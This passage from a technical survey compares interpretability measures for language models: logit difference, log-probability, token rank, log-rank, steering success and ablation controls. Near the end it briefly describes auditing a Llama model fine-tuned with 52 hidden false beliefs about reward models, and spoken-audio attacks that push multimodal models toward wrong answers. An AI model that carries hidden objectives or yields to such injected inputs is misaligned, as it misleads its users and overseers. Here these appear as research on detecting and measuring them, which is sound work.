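They preferred log-probability because a probability cannot drop by more than its starting value, and the models' starting probabilities were lower in languages with little training text. If an answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in English and from 0.2 to 0.1 in Yoruba, the drops are 0.45 and 0.1, but its log-probability drops by 0.69 in both languages. An answer's log-probability still falls when the logit of any other option rises, whereas the logit difference between two chosen tokens depends only on those two logits.

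The two continuous measures put individual answers in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. Agreement on size was weaker, with ordinary correlations of at least 0.67 across all pairs of the three measures. A researcher could evidently have used either continuous measure here to find which prompts moved most, but the choice has more effect on averages and comparisons between groups.

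Resck and colleagues' main test was such a comparison. They expected models to depend more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text, and expected this pattern to be stronger for knowledge questions than for mathematics and logic. The table shows the difference between the trends for these two kinds of question, per tenfold increase in a language's training text. Negative values support the hypothesis.

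| Change to the reasoning | Probability | Log-probability | Share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first third | −0.009 | −0.31 | −0.002 |
| Replace with dots | −0.034 | −0.23 | −0.026 |
| Reverse one word | −0.016 | −0.17 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | −0.002 | −0.19 | +0.003 |

Eleven of the twelve values are negative, and the results for dots and reversed words were statistically significant on every measure. The columns have different units, so the sizes of their values can't be compared. Paraphrasing, in the last row, supports the hypothesis when measured in log-probability but provides essentially no support on the other two measures. A conclusion based on paraphrasing alone would therefore depend on the choice of measure.

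### Logit difference and changed answers

Counting changed answers is easy to explain and measures something a user would notice, but it misses shifts like those in Huang and Liu's experiment, which left the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues put numbers on the loss. They patched GPT-2 small between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, aiming to make it choose the wrong name, and measured the fractional decrease in the gap:

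fractional decrease = 1 − (patched gap ÷ original gap)

At 100% the gap is zero and the names are tied. At 200% it is as large as before but in favour of the wrong name. The formula has the same weakness as recovery when the original gap is small, although here that gap was positive on more than 99% of prompts. They set the average decrease beside the share of patched runs in which the model gave the wrong name:

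| What they patched | Average fractional decrease | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction within that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| A direction computed from attention scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the second row, the patch removed nearly half the gap and changed the answer on about one prompt in 24. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component responsible for half of the model's preference is significant even if it never changes an answer alone, because models often spread one signal over several components. They add that three components like this one would be enough to reverse the prediction. This assumes that the three effects roughly add up, but the general point holds without that assumption, since a count of changed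 answers would have made the patch look negligible. Heimersheim and Nanda raise a similar objection to measures based on token rank.

In the third row, the average logit difference fell by 111.5%, past the point where the two names have equal logits, yet the model gave the wrong name in fewer than half the runs. A few large reversals can push the average decrease over 100%, and a third token may also have had the highest logit in some runs.

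The paper presents the 46.7% decrease as an illusion. Patching the whole MLP layer, which contains that direction, slightly strengthened the correct preference. The direction combines a part that differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. Patching along the direction carries the variation of the first part into the second, which activates a normally inactive pathway. When the researchers removed the first part, the decrease fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A large shift in the logit gap therefore shows that an intervention can change the preference, but not whether the model normally uses that pathway.

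Counting changed answers can miss a small average effect, because such an effect changes only answers that were already close to a tie. In a newer experiment by Resck and colleagues, all four models showed the expected difference between knowledge and reasoning questions when it was measured by log-probability. Qwen2.5-7B's difference was small, and it disappeared when they counted changed answers instead.

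### Choosing between candidate mechanisms

Researchers also use logit difference to choose between explanations of a behaviour. They propose a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections thought to produce the behaviour. They then replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how well it preserves the model's output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores identify the better of two circuits of the same size. For most tasks, the better circuit was the one that gave the same answers as the intact model on a larger share of 100 new prompts. They call it misranking when the worse circuit gets the better score.

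Their main score was KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities over all outputs differ from the intact model's. Among circuits produced by four automatic search methods, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Misranking also occurred when they scored the same runs by logit difference and by probability difference.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a small change near a tie can alter an answer while a larger change elsewhere may not. But the losses were often too large for near-ties to explain. In a separate set of circuits that the researchers made by editing known ones, 1,471 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least 5 percentage points in performance on the new prompts.

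The replacement signals seem to be a large part of the cause. On a task about comparing years, KL divergence misranked 4.4% of the edited pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues took 100 persistent misrankings and restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed 96 of them. Because they selected these cases, 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general. The result still suggests that circuits often rank higher because they handle artificial inputs well. A circuit's logit difference is more convincing if it persists under several kinds of replacement and the circuit also gives the same answers as the model on new prompts.

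### Steering

Studies of steering vectors have made the logit gap a standard measure of success. Tan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour in question (agreeing with the user, say) and one not. They defined two quantities:

propensity = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

steerability = slope of the best-fitting line through the average propensity at each steering strength

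They used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 0.8 means that each extra unit of strength adds about 0.8 to the average gap. They chose logits over probabilities partly because logits, which haven't gone through a softmax, should respond more linearly to changes in activations and so suit a straight-line fit.

The slope of the average line equals the average of the slopes for individual prompts, so a slope of 0.5 could mean that every prompt has a slope of 0.5, or that half have a slope of 2.0 and the other half −1.0. Tan and colleagues found such opposing responses when they tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. On many of the less steerable datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour for almost half the prompts.

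In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this directly as the share of prompts with a shift below zero. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, with 500 test prompts each, using vectors built from seven types of training prompt. All seven types moved the average logit difference in the intended direction, but about one-third of individual prompts moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. In his thesis, Braun found that a smaller share of prompts moved the wrong way when the training examples' activations differed in a consistent direction. This suggests that steering fails partly because a single vector describes some behaviours poorly.

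Option letters account for some of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the behaviour, but the models were still easier to steer toward one letter than the other. Subtracting the unsteered gap removes a fixed preference for "B" but not this bias, which affects the shift itself, so researchers need to report shifts separately for each letter.

Llama-2 dates from 2023, but later work still uses the measure and has the same problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) keeps the same definitions of propensity and steerability. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic. The objection about unlikely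 tokens therefore matters in practice, because tuning the strength to maximize the logit difference would lead to a setting that ruins the model's output.

One steering vector can shift the preference more than another just because it disturbs the model more. One way to guard against this is to compare vectors when their side effects are equal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applies each vector at six strengths, measures its side effects on 200 neutral sentences, and interpolates to estimate how far it shifts the preference at a fixed level of side effects.

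Even a clear shift in logit difference at one position may not carry over to text the model generates freely. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a small add-on network trained under teacher forcing, in which the model reads a supplied answer and predicts each of its tokens from the ones before it. The add-on raised the logit margin in that setting but had no effect when the model generated freely. The test covered only eight tasks, so it is a reason to check generated text but weak evidence about how often the logit margin and the generated text diverge.

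A logit difference of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1 in any model, but typical gaps may be much wider in one model than in another, so a shift that is large for one can be routine for the other. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the datasets within each model. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2 also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen-1.5, with a correlation of 0.769. A researcher who needs to compare sizes can divide each shift by the standard deviation of that model's unmodified gaps across the same prompts, and report the raw shifts as well.

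## Measuring preference by token rank

Token ranks depend only on the order of a model's logits, not on their typical scale. Unlike the logit difference, they also show where the two candidates stand among all the tokens the model could have produced. However, ranks do not show how far apart the tokens' logits are.

### The rank measures in use

A token's rank in the full vocabulary is

token rank = 1 + number of tokens with a higher logit

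*LLM Microscope* (2025) uses this rank alongside other signals from inside a model to study whether the model's answers are correct. A probability alone can be ambiguous. A token with a probability of 0.01 may rank first after "The", where hundreds of words could follow, but much lower after "Harriet Tub", where one continuation is nearly certain.

Researchers derive several other measures from token rank. The last two columns give their values for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

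| Measure | Definition | At rank 1 | At rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | log(rank) | 0 | 4.61 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ rank | 1 | 0.01 |
| Normalized rank | (vocabulary size − rank) ÷ (vocabulary size − 1) | 1 | 0.998 |
| Top-k membership, with k = 10 | 1 if the rank is k or better, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rank among the candidates compares only the tokens the researcher has chosen. With two candidates, it gives only the sign of the logit difference. It is more useful for multiple-choice questions, where it shows which option the model ranks highest.

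Top-k membership treats the first token and the hundredth alike if k is 100. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models trained to have a particular quirk and converts differences in activations into a score for every token. At each position, a second language model judges which of the top 100 tokens relate to the quirk. The study compensates for the equal treatment by summing the probabilities of those tokens, so a relevant token with a probability of 40% counts for far more than one with 0.01%.

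### What moves a rank

A token's rank changes only when its logit crosses another token's. In the GPT-2 small example, "John" is third with a logit of 15.35, behind "the" at 15.38 and "Mary" at 18.09. If no other logit changes, a rise of 0.04 moves "John" to second place, but reaching first takes a rise of about 2.7. A token's rank can also change while its own logit stays the same, if another token's logit rises or falls past it.

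The size of a rank shift therefore depends on how densely the logits are packed where the token moves. *Top-nσ* (2024), a paper on sampling text from models, reports that the vast majority of logits follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that informative tokens form a separate region. The table shows how a token's rank changes when its logit rises by 1 from different points in such a distribution. It uses an invented vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

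| Logit | Token rank | Places gained | Fall in log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 25,001 → 15,428 | 9,573 | 0.48 |
| 4 → 5 | 1,139 → 311 | 828 | 1.30 |
| 6 → 7 | 68 → 13 | 55 | 1.65 |
| 8 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 2 | 1.10 |

In every row, the token's odds relative to any other token rise by a factor of 2.7, but the number of places it gains in the ranking ranges from 2 to 9,573.

Differences in density can even make the rank gap and the logit gap move in opposite directions. Suppose the target ranks first by two logits, and the competitor has a logit of 4 in the distribution above. An intervention lowers the target's logit by 0.5 and the competitor's by 0.1, so the logit gap shrinks by 0.4. But the rank gap grows by about 140, because the target stays first while the competitor falls that many places.

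Rounding can create ties by giving tokens with different logits the same value. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that, between 8 and 16, can represent only multiples of 0.0625. In that format, "the" and "John" would both have a logit of 15.375. Just above a logit of 4 in the invented distribution, about 40 tokens would share each representable value, so a token's rank would be uncertain by about 40 places. Computing the final logits at higher precision removes most ties. A researcher can give any tokens that remain tied the average of their ranks.

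### Rescaling and different vocabularies

Ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the logits, such as softmax, taking logarithms of the probabilities or dividing by a temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 reduces the odds of "Mary" against "John" from 15.4:1 to 1.3:1, but their ranks are still 1 and 3. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) notes that sampling from the k most probable tokens uses the same set of tokens at every temperature. Sets defined by a probability threshold instead grow as the temperature rises.

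This invariance helps when an intervention changes the scale in the model's final normalization and shrinks every logit by the same factor. The logit difference shrinks too, but the token ranks don't change. However, a researcher who wants to know whether the model became less decisive can't tell from the ranks.

Log-probabilities give the same ranks as logits, which is useful because some commercial services return only log-probabilities. Kocher and colleagues point out that these services often return them for only a few top tokens. If a service returns five, a researcher knows only that any other token ranks 6 or worse, and cannot detect a move from rank 400 to rank 7.

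Ranks are harder to compare between models with vocabularies of different sizes. A rank of 1,000 is in the top 2% of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens and the top 0.4% of Qwen3.5's 248,320. Normalized rank adjusts for this by giving the share of other tokens that rank below a given token. *REVEAL* (2026) averages it over the distinct content tokens in a response, and proves that a random ordering of the vocabulary gives 0.5 on average, whatever the vocabulary's size. The standard deviation under random ordering falls from about 0.29 for one token to about 0.04 when averaged over fifty.

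A score above 0.5 is only weak evidence of a preference. *REVEAL* warns that real token ranks are not uniformly distributed, because token frequency and the task's vocabulary can systematically favour some tokens. A common word may score well above 0.5 on almost any prompt. The token's score on unrelated prompts, or on the same prompt before the intervention, is a more realistic baseline than 0.5.

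Normalizing can also distort the comparison. If most of the larger vocabulary's extra tokens belong to other languages, they will probably rank low after an English prompt. A word at rank 1,000 then has about as many plausible alternatives in either model, but its normalized rank is 0.980 in the smaller vocabulary and 0.996 in the larger. One solution is to rank only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. No form of rank helps if one model has a single token for the target and the other splits it into several.

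### Log-rank

A token at rank r has a probability of at most 1/r, because at least r tokens, including itself, are at least as probable as it is. This limit is 50% at rank 2 and about 0.025% at ranks 4,001 and 4,002. A fall from rank 1 to 2 and a fall from 4,001 to 4,002 are both a raw rank difference of one, but the first changes the model's top answer and the second has almost no practical effect.

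Log-rank fixes this by measuring ratios between ranks. The fall from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the log-rank, and the fall from 4,001 to 4,002 adds 0.00025. Reciprocal rank also gives the first move more weight, but it is much more concentrated on the top few places:

| Improvement in rank | Places gained | Fall in log-rank | Rise in reciprocal rank | Enters the top 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | No, already in |
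| 20 → 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.05 | No, already in |
| 101 → 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 10,000 → 101 | 9,899 | 4.60 | 0.0098 | No |

Reciprocal rank suits questions about what the model is likely to output. Log-rank is better for detecting a token's rise from obscurity.

The choice between rank and log-rank has a large effect on averages. Suppose the target moves from rank 2 to rank 1 on nine prompts and from rank 4,001 to rank 4,101 on a tenth. The average rank gets worse by 9.1 places because of that one prompt, while the average log-rank improves by 0.62.

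To compare two candidates, the corresponding measure is

log-rank gap = log(rank of competitor) − log(rank of target)

In the first Paris and Rome example, Paris stayed at rank 1 while Rome rose from 6 to 3. The log-rank gap fell from 1.79 to 1.10, a shift of −0.69. Dividing every rank by the vocabulary size would not change this result, because the size cancels when the log-ranks are subtracted. Ranks must start at 1 here, since the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

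Under one assumption, the log-rank gap is proportional to the logit gap. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, assume for a theoretical analysis that the probability of the token at rank k is proportional to k^(−α), a power law modelled on word frequencies. Taking logarithms gives

logit gap = α × log-rank gap

Comparing "Mary" with the tokens at ranks 2, 3 and 5 gives α values of 3.9, 2.5 and 2.0, so no single α fits the GPT-2 small figures. The bell-shaped distribution in *Top-nσ* does not follow a power law either, and in the table based on it, equal rises in logit produced unequal falls in log-rank. So although log-rank tracks logits more closely than raw rank does, it cannot replace them.

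### The case against ranks

Heimersheim and Nanda object to ranks, accuracy and top-k scores because these measures are discrete. A discrete measure, such as a count of changed answers, registers a component's contribution only if it pushes the result past a threshold. It can therefore make important components look irrelevant, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happened to push the result past the threshold.

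The GPT-2 small prompt shows how this could happen. If five components each added 0.6 to the logit of "John" and changed nothing else, the first would take "John" from third place to second, the next three would leave its rank unchanged, and the fifth would take it to first. Logits would show the five contributions as equal, because contributions to a logit add up.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotting several measures across the layers. The rank curve jumps around layer 15, where the correct answer moves to second place and then first, but it is insensitive to the other changes. For example, around layer 17 the logit difference increases modestly and the probability jumps, while the rank curve stays flat.

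This objection is strongest near the top of the ranking, where neighbouring logits can be far apart. The thousands of tokens in the bulk of the distribution have closely spaced logits, so rank behaves almost like a continuous measure there. This creates the opposite problem, since a trivial change in a token's logit can move it hundreds of places.

Heimersheim and Nanda accept discrete measures for confirmatory work, where a researcher patches many components at once to check a proposed circuit. The researcher then wants to know whether the model still gets the answer right, and accuracy measures this directly. Partial effects are important in exploratory work, where a researcher patches components one at a time to find out which ones matter. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures in any case, and trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

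Logit difference also has a weakness, which they consider particularly concerning. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and so raise the logit difference, as if it had restored the right answer. They list discrete measures as avoiding this false positive.

That protection comes from tracking the target's own rank, and comparing two ranks can lose it. Suppose the wrong answer starts at rank 1 and the right one at rank 5, and a damaging patch moves them to 900 and 1,000. The log-rank gap rises from −1.61 to −0.11, which looks like a gain for the right answer even though it has fallen 995 places. Researchers should therefore report both ranks along with the gap.

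### The case for measuring against the whole vocabulary

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, make the case for scores that take the rest of the vocabulary into account. They studied how Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. They recommend using softmax probabilities alongside logits for three reasons:

1. Probabilities give insight into where the answer letters rank in the vocabulary, which affects what the model outputs when it always picks the top token.
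2. They make models with different logit scales easier to compare.
3. They separate changes specific to the answer letters from changes to every token. In Olmo 7B Instruct, for example, the last layer raised the logits of all tokens, which had no effect on their probabilities.

At each layer, Wiegreffe and colleagues recorded the logits and probabilities of the answer letters, the highest value of any other token, and the logit difference between the predicted letter and the next-highest letter, but they did not measure token ranks. Comparing a letter with the highest other token shows whether the letter ranks first, but not what its rank is otherwise. Their argument supports ranks only indirectly, although all three of their reasons also apply to ranks. Ranks satisfy the second reason better than probabilities do, because spreading out a model's logits changes the probabilities but not the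 ranks.

Their results also show that comparing only the candidates can miss how strongly the model prefers them to other tokens. They scored accuracy by checking which of the four letters had the highest probability. By that measure, Olmo 7B Instruct did about as well without worked examples in the prompt as with three. But the chosen letter far surpassed the rest of the vocabulary and took nearly all the probability only when the prompt included the examples.

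In another test, the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. Partway through its computation, Olmo gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, and it switched to Q, Z, R and X only at layer 29. Ranking only those four letters would have hidden this intermediate stage.

### Rank and probability across layers

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest evidence that rank and probability can respond to different parts of a model, in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They gave GPT-2 and BERT models English idioms without the last word, such as "play it by", and counted an idiom as memorized if the model completed it correctly. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of 814. They then applied the model's final scoring step to the activations at every layer to track the predicted word's rank and probability from layer to layer.

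For memorized idioms in GPT-2 medium, the predicted word started at an average rank of about 6,000 and rose to the top rank in the earlier layers, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the later layers, its probability rose steeply and ended above 0.6. Arithmetic explains part of the separation between these two phases, because a word at rank 100 cannot have a probability above 1%. But it does not explain why the phases were much less distinct for idioms the model had not memorized and for ordinary sentences.

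Haviv and colleagues then intervened on 100 memorized idioms. They zeroed parts of the MLP layers' output, in up to three adjacent layers at a time, and measured the target's average change in rank and probability:

| Layers of GPT-2 medium | Effect on the target's rank | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Fell more than 6,000 places | Large fall |
| Other lower layers | Fell by more than 20 places, and by 60 for layers 2 to 4 | Fell by up to 50% |
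| Upper layers (11 to 24) | No effect | Fell by up to 33% |

The lower layers affected both rank and probability, while the upper layers affected only probability. Someone who recorded only ranks would have concluded that the upper layers had no effect. The target began at rank 1, so it could lose much of its probability lead without dropping in rank.

Ranks were also less informative than probabilities when the researchers used the layer-by-layer values to tell memorized idioms from other idioms. For GPT-2 medium, a simple classifier was right 84.6% of the time using probabilities and 63.2% using ranks, compared with 50% by chance. Adding ranks to the probabilities reduced accuracy to 83.6%. Raw ranks in the thousands may have hidden small but important differences near the top of the ranking. With ranks plotted on a logarithmic scale, the difference between memorized and other idioms looked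 smaller in the early layers and larger in the upper ones.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar division between layers in Olmo 7B Instruct, a newer model than GPT-2 and BERT. Patching showed that layer 24 largely determined which letter the model would choose. Layers 26 and 29 then increased that letter's logit and probability the most.

### Ranks for telling models apart

Two later studies used ranks to detect differences between whole models. Zhu and colleagues wanted to check whether a company selling access to an open model was running that model or a cheaper version with its weights stored at lower precision. They compared five ways of scoring a response using the genuine model's predictions: log-likelihood, average token rank, average log-rank, entropy (how spread out the predictions are) and the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank.

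Zhu and colleagues ran 500 trials per comparison, each with 10 prompts and 50 responses per prompt from both models. Log-rank consistently separated the two models' responses best, so they used it to build a test that checks whether the service's responses have log-rank scores typical of the genuine model. The test had some success detecting 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which differ less from the originals, its average detection rate was about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

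This is good evidence for preferring log-rank to raw rank when averaging over many tokens. It is not evidence that log-rank is better than logit difference, because none of the five scores compared two candidate tokens. The test also measured the ranks of sampled tokens. If a model samples low-ranked tokens more often, the average rank of its sampled tokens changes even when the order of the vocabulary stays the same at every step. The ranks of a fixed pair of tokens on a fixed prompt would not change in that case.

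Kocher and colleagues wanted to discover what a model had learned in fine-tuning without knowing which words to look for. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts, usually 1,000 texts with 30 positions each. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. Because they ranked tokens by the change in logit, a token could make the list and still be a very unlikely output.

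The counts were informative even on unrelated text. One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The mean or median change in each token's logit worked less well, but Kocher and colleagues describe those results only as noisy or null, so the size of the difference is unclear.

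A likely reason is that counting limits the influence of any one position. If one token's logit rises by 30 at one of 100 positions and another's rises by 3 at ten of them, both have the same average change, but the first can appear on only one list and the second on up to ten. Counting the positions at which a token's logit rose by any amount also gave promising results, which fits this explanation. Very short lists worked worse than lists of 100 or more.

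Top-k counting is therefore a good way to search a large vocabulary for candidates. Once the search has found a target and a competitor, their logits give the size of each change, which the counts discard.

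## Reading the two measures when the top answer is right and when it is wrong

In any single run, ties aside, the logit gap and the rank gap identify the same preferred candidate. They can differ on how strong the preference is and on whether an intervention strengthened it. How they differ depends on whether the model's answer was initially right, mainly because a target already at rank 1 cannot rise any higher.

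### Where the two gaps must agree

The proof takes two lines:

1. If the target's logit is higher, then every token above the target is also above the competitor, and so is the target itself. The competitor's rank is therefore larger by at least 1, which makes the rank gap positive.
2. Swapping the two tokens shows that a negative logit gap always comes with a negative rank gap.

The same counting gives the size of the rank gap:

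size of rank gap = 1 + number of tokens with logits between the two candidates'

The logit difference is the distance between the two candidates' logits, and the rank difference depends on how many other tokens have logits between them. An intervention can change either measure without changing the other.

If an intervention reverses the model's preference between the two candidates, the logit gap and the rank gap change sign in the same direction, so their shifts have the same sign. The shifts can have opposite signs only when the same candidate leads before and after the intervention.

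Neither the logit difference nor the rank difference is enough to tell whether the model's answer is right. If the target is Paris, for example, it can score above Rome but below "the", so both differences favor Paris even though the model's top answer is wrong. The sign of the logit difference matches correctness only when the competitor is the highest-scoring token other than the target, which is how Xu and colleagues choose it. When the model answers wrongly, that competitor is its top answer.

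Studies also differ in what they count as correct. The strictest definition requires the target to be the top answer in the whole vocabulary. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* requires only that the right letter score highest among the option letters. *Mechanist* (2026) requires only that the right completion have a higher total log-probability than one distractor. A model can pass either of the looser tests while its top answer is something else.

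### Three worked cases

The logits below are invented. The target is the right answer in all three cases.

| | Target: logit (rank) | Competitor: logit (rank) | Logit gap | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before | Paris 15.0 (1) | Rome 11.0 (3) | 4.0 | 2 |
| Right answer, after | Paris 12.5 (1) | Rome 11.0 (3) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, before | Paris 6.0 (40) | Rome 12.0 (1) | −6.0 | −39 |
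| Wrong answer, after | Paris 6.5 (22) | Rome 12.0 (1) | −5.5 | −21 |
| Opposite shifts, before | 10.0 (1) | 9.0 (2) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Opposite shifts, after | 8.0 (1) | 7.5 (7) | 0.5 | 6 |

**Right answer.** The intervention lowers Paris by 2.5 and leaves every other logit alone, including "the", which is second at 12.0. The odds of Paris against Rome fall from about 55 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. No token changes places, so the rank gap stays at 2, as it would for any Paris logit above 12.0. (Zero shifts like this one also need special handling in a paired test.)

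The model is nevertheless much closer to giving a different answer, because Paris's lead over "the" has shrunk from 3.0 to 0.5. If Paris's logit fell by another 0.6, "the" would become the top answer, although Paris would still lead Rome by 0.9. Someone who recorded only the logit difference between Paris and Rome would see a smaller preference for Paris but would not know that the model had stopped answering "Paris".

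In the wrong-answer case, Rome is the top answer and Paris gains half a logit. Logits are densely packed around rank 40, so this small rise moves Paris past 18 tokens. This closes nearly half of the gap to Rome by rank, about a sixth by log rank, and one twelfth by logit.

Averaging these first two cases gives a logit-gap shift of −1.0 and a rank-gap shift of +9. The prompt the model got right makes the logit average negative, while the rank average comes entirely from the prompt it got wrong. Pooling right and wrong answers could therefore make an intervention appear to hurt the target or help it, depending on the measure.

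The two measures move in opposite directions here. The target's logit falls by 2.0 and the competitor's by 1.5, so the logit gap halves from 1.0 to 0.5. The rank gap grows from 1 to 6 because five other tokens, whose logits stayed between 7.5 and 8.0, now rank between the two.

Both figures are accurate. The logit difference shifted because the competitor's logit rose relative to the target's, and the rank gap grew because the competitor fell past five tokens outside the comparison. The bigger change is that both candidates became less likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Together they held at most 77% of the probability before the intervention and at most 35% afterwards. Opposite shifts are therefore a reason to check each candidate's rank and their combined probability before drawing any conclusion about preference.

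### Why correct answers seem to get worse

A target at rank 1 can only stay there or fall. Suppose its logit is 1.0 above the second-ranked competitor's on every correct prompt, and a meaningless disturbance raises or lowers that gap by 1.5 with equal probability. The logit gap doesn't change on average. But the target drops to rank 2 on half the prompts and cannot rise on the others, so its average rank worsens by 0.5 and the average rank gap falls by 1. Accuracy on these prompts drops from 100% to 50%. A researcher could mistake any of these losses for evidence that the intervention removed something the model needed.

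The logit gap has no upper limit, but random ablations can still shift it in a predictable direction. If the direct contributions of 100 components add up to a gap of 4.0, their average is 0.04, so removing one at random lowers the gap by 0.04 on average. If they add up to −6.0, removing one at random raises the gap by 0.06 on average. This calculation ignores how later components respond, but it shows why the baseline need not be zero and why even a random ablation can appear to harm right answers and help wrong ones.

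An intervention that shrinks all the logits by the same factor produces a stronger version of this pattern. Halving every logit turns a logit difference of 4.0 into 2.0 and one of −6.0 into −3.0. The logit difference therefore falls by 2.0 when the top answer is right and rises by 3.0 when it is wrong, although the scaling adds no information about either question and leaves the ranks unchanged.

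### Matched random controls

The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment with a random intervention of the same kind and size, then subtract:

effect beyond the control = mean shift under the intervention − mean shift under matched random interventions

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses this approach for attention heads that appear to fetch evidence from the input. For each set of heads it zeroes, it also zeroes the same number of other heads in each layer, chosen at random with three seeds. It reports how much more the task score drops than it does on average in the random ablations. Matching by layer matters because removing heads from some layers may be more disruptive, whatever those heads do. The study also measures effects on examples not used to select the heads, since heads chosen for a large effect on some examples tend to show a smaller effect on others.

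Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used 100 examples to find the heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right word the most, then measured their effects on another 100:

| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability | Range |
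|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range is a 95% interval for the selected heads and covers the middle 90% of draws for the controls. None of the 1,000 draws in either control reached 0.412. The layer-matched control has the higher average, and its whole range is above zero.

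Huang removed one head at a time and then averaged the effects over different sets of five, so drawing 1,000 sets took no additional model runs. However, this method does not measure the effect of removing five heads together. The study of retrieval heads removed whole sets, but used only three random draws.

A control also helps test whether an effect is specific to one task. On simple addition problems, removing the same five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.27 on average. The effects on the two tasks differed by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets produced a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets produced one at least that large. The heads clearly matter for copying words, but there is only weak evidence that their effect is specific to copying.

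Controls cannot make up for an ablation that removes the wrong part of the model. Huang found that an existing program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. The program's estimates of each head's importance had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the top five heads shared no heads.

The matched control for a change to a prompt or other input is neutral material of a similar kind. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added speech to videos to push models toward a wrong option. Speech that stated the content of the wrong option lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by 28.8 percentage points, while random speech lowered it by 0.4. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from the content of the speech rather than the presence of an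 extra voice.

In other experiments the control accounts for much more of the effect. The sycophancy study inserted a sentence in which someone claimed that a particular option was right. Its control sentence only mentioned the option, as in "One of the listed options is B". This mention moved the models 50% to 100% as far as a claim from a professor who specialized in the topic. Without the control, all of the movement after the professor's claim would have looked like deference to an expert.

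### What can happen to a wrong answer

A target that starts at rank 40 can rise or fall, so its rank does not have the one-sided bias of a target at rank 1. Accuracy, however, cannot fall further when the answer is already wrong. In Huang's addition task, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the answers right, so accuracy could not show the damage from removing the five heads. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 before any ablation and could still fall.

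The word-copying task had the opposite problem. GPT-2 small got 99.5% right, but the average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. The right word usually led by enough that its probability could fall considerably without changing the answer. Near such a ceiling, accuracy can drop after large losses but may not change after smaller ones. Huang repeated the experiment on the smaller DistilGPT2. The floor on addition appeared again, but accuracy on copying was only 90.0%, so only GPT-2 small was near the ceiling.

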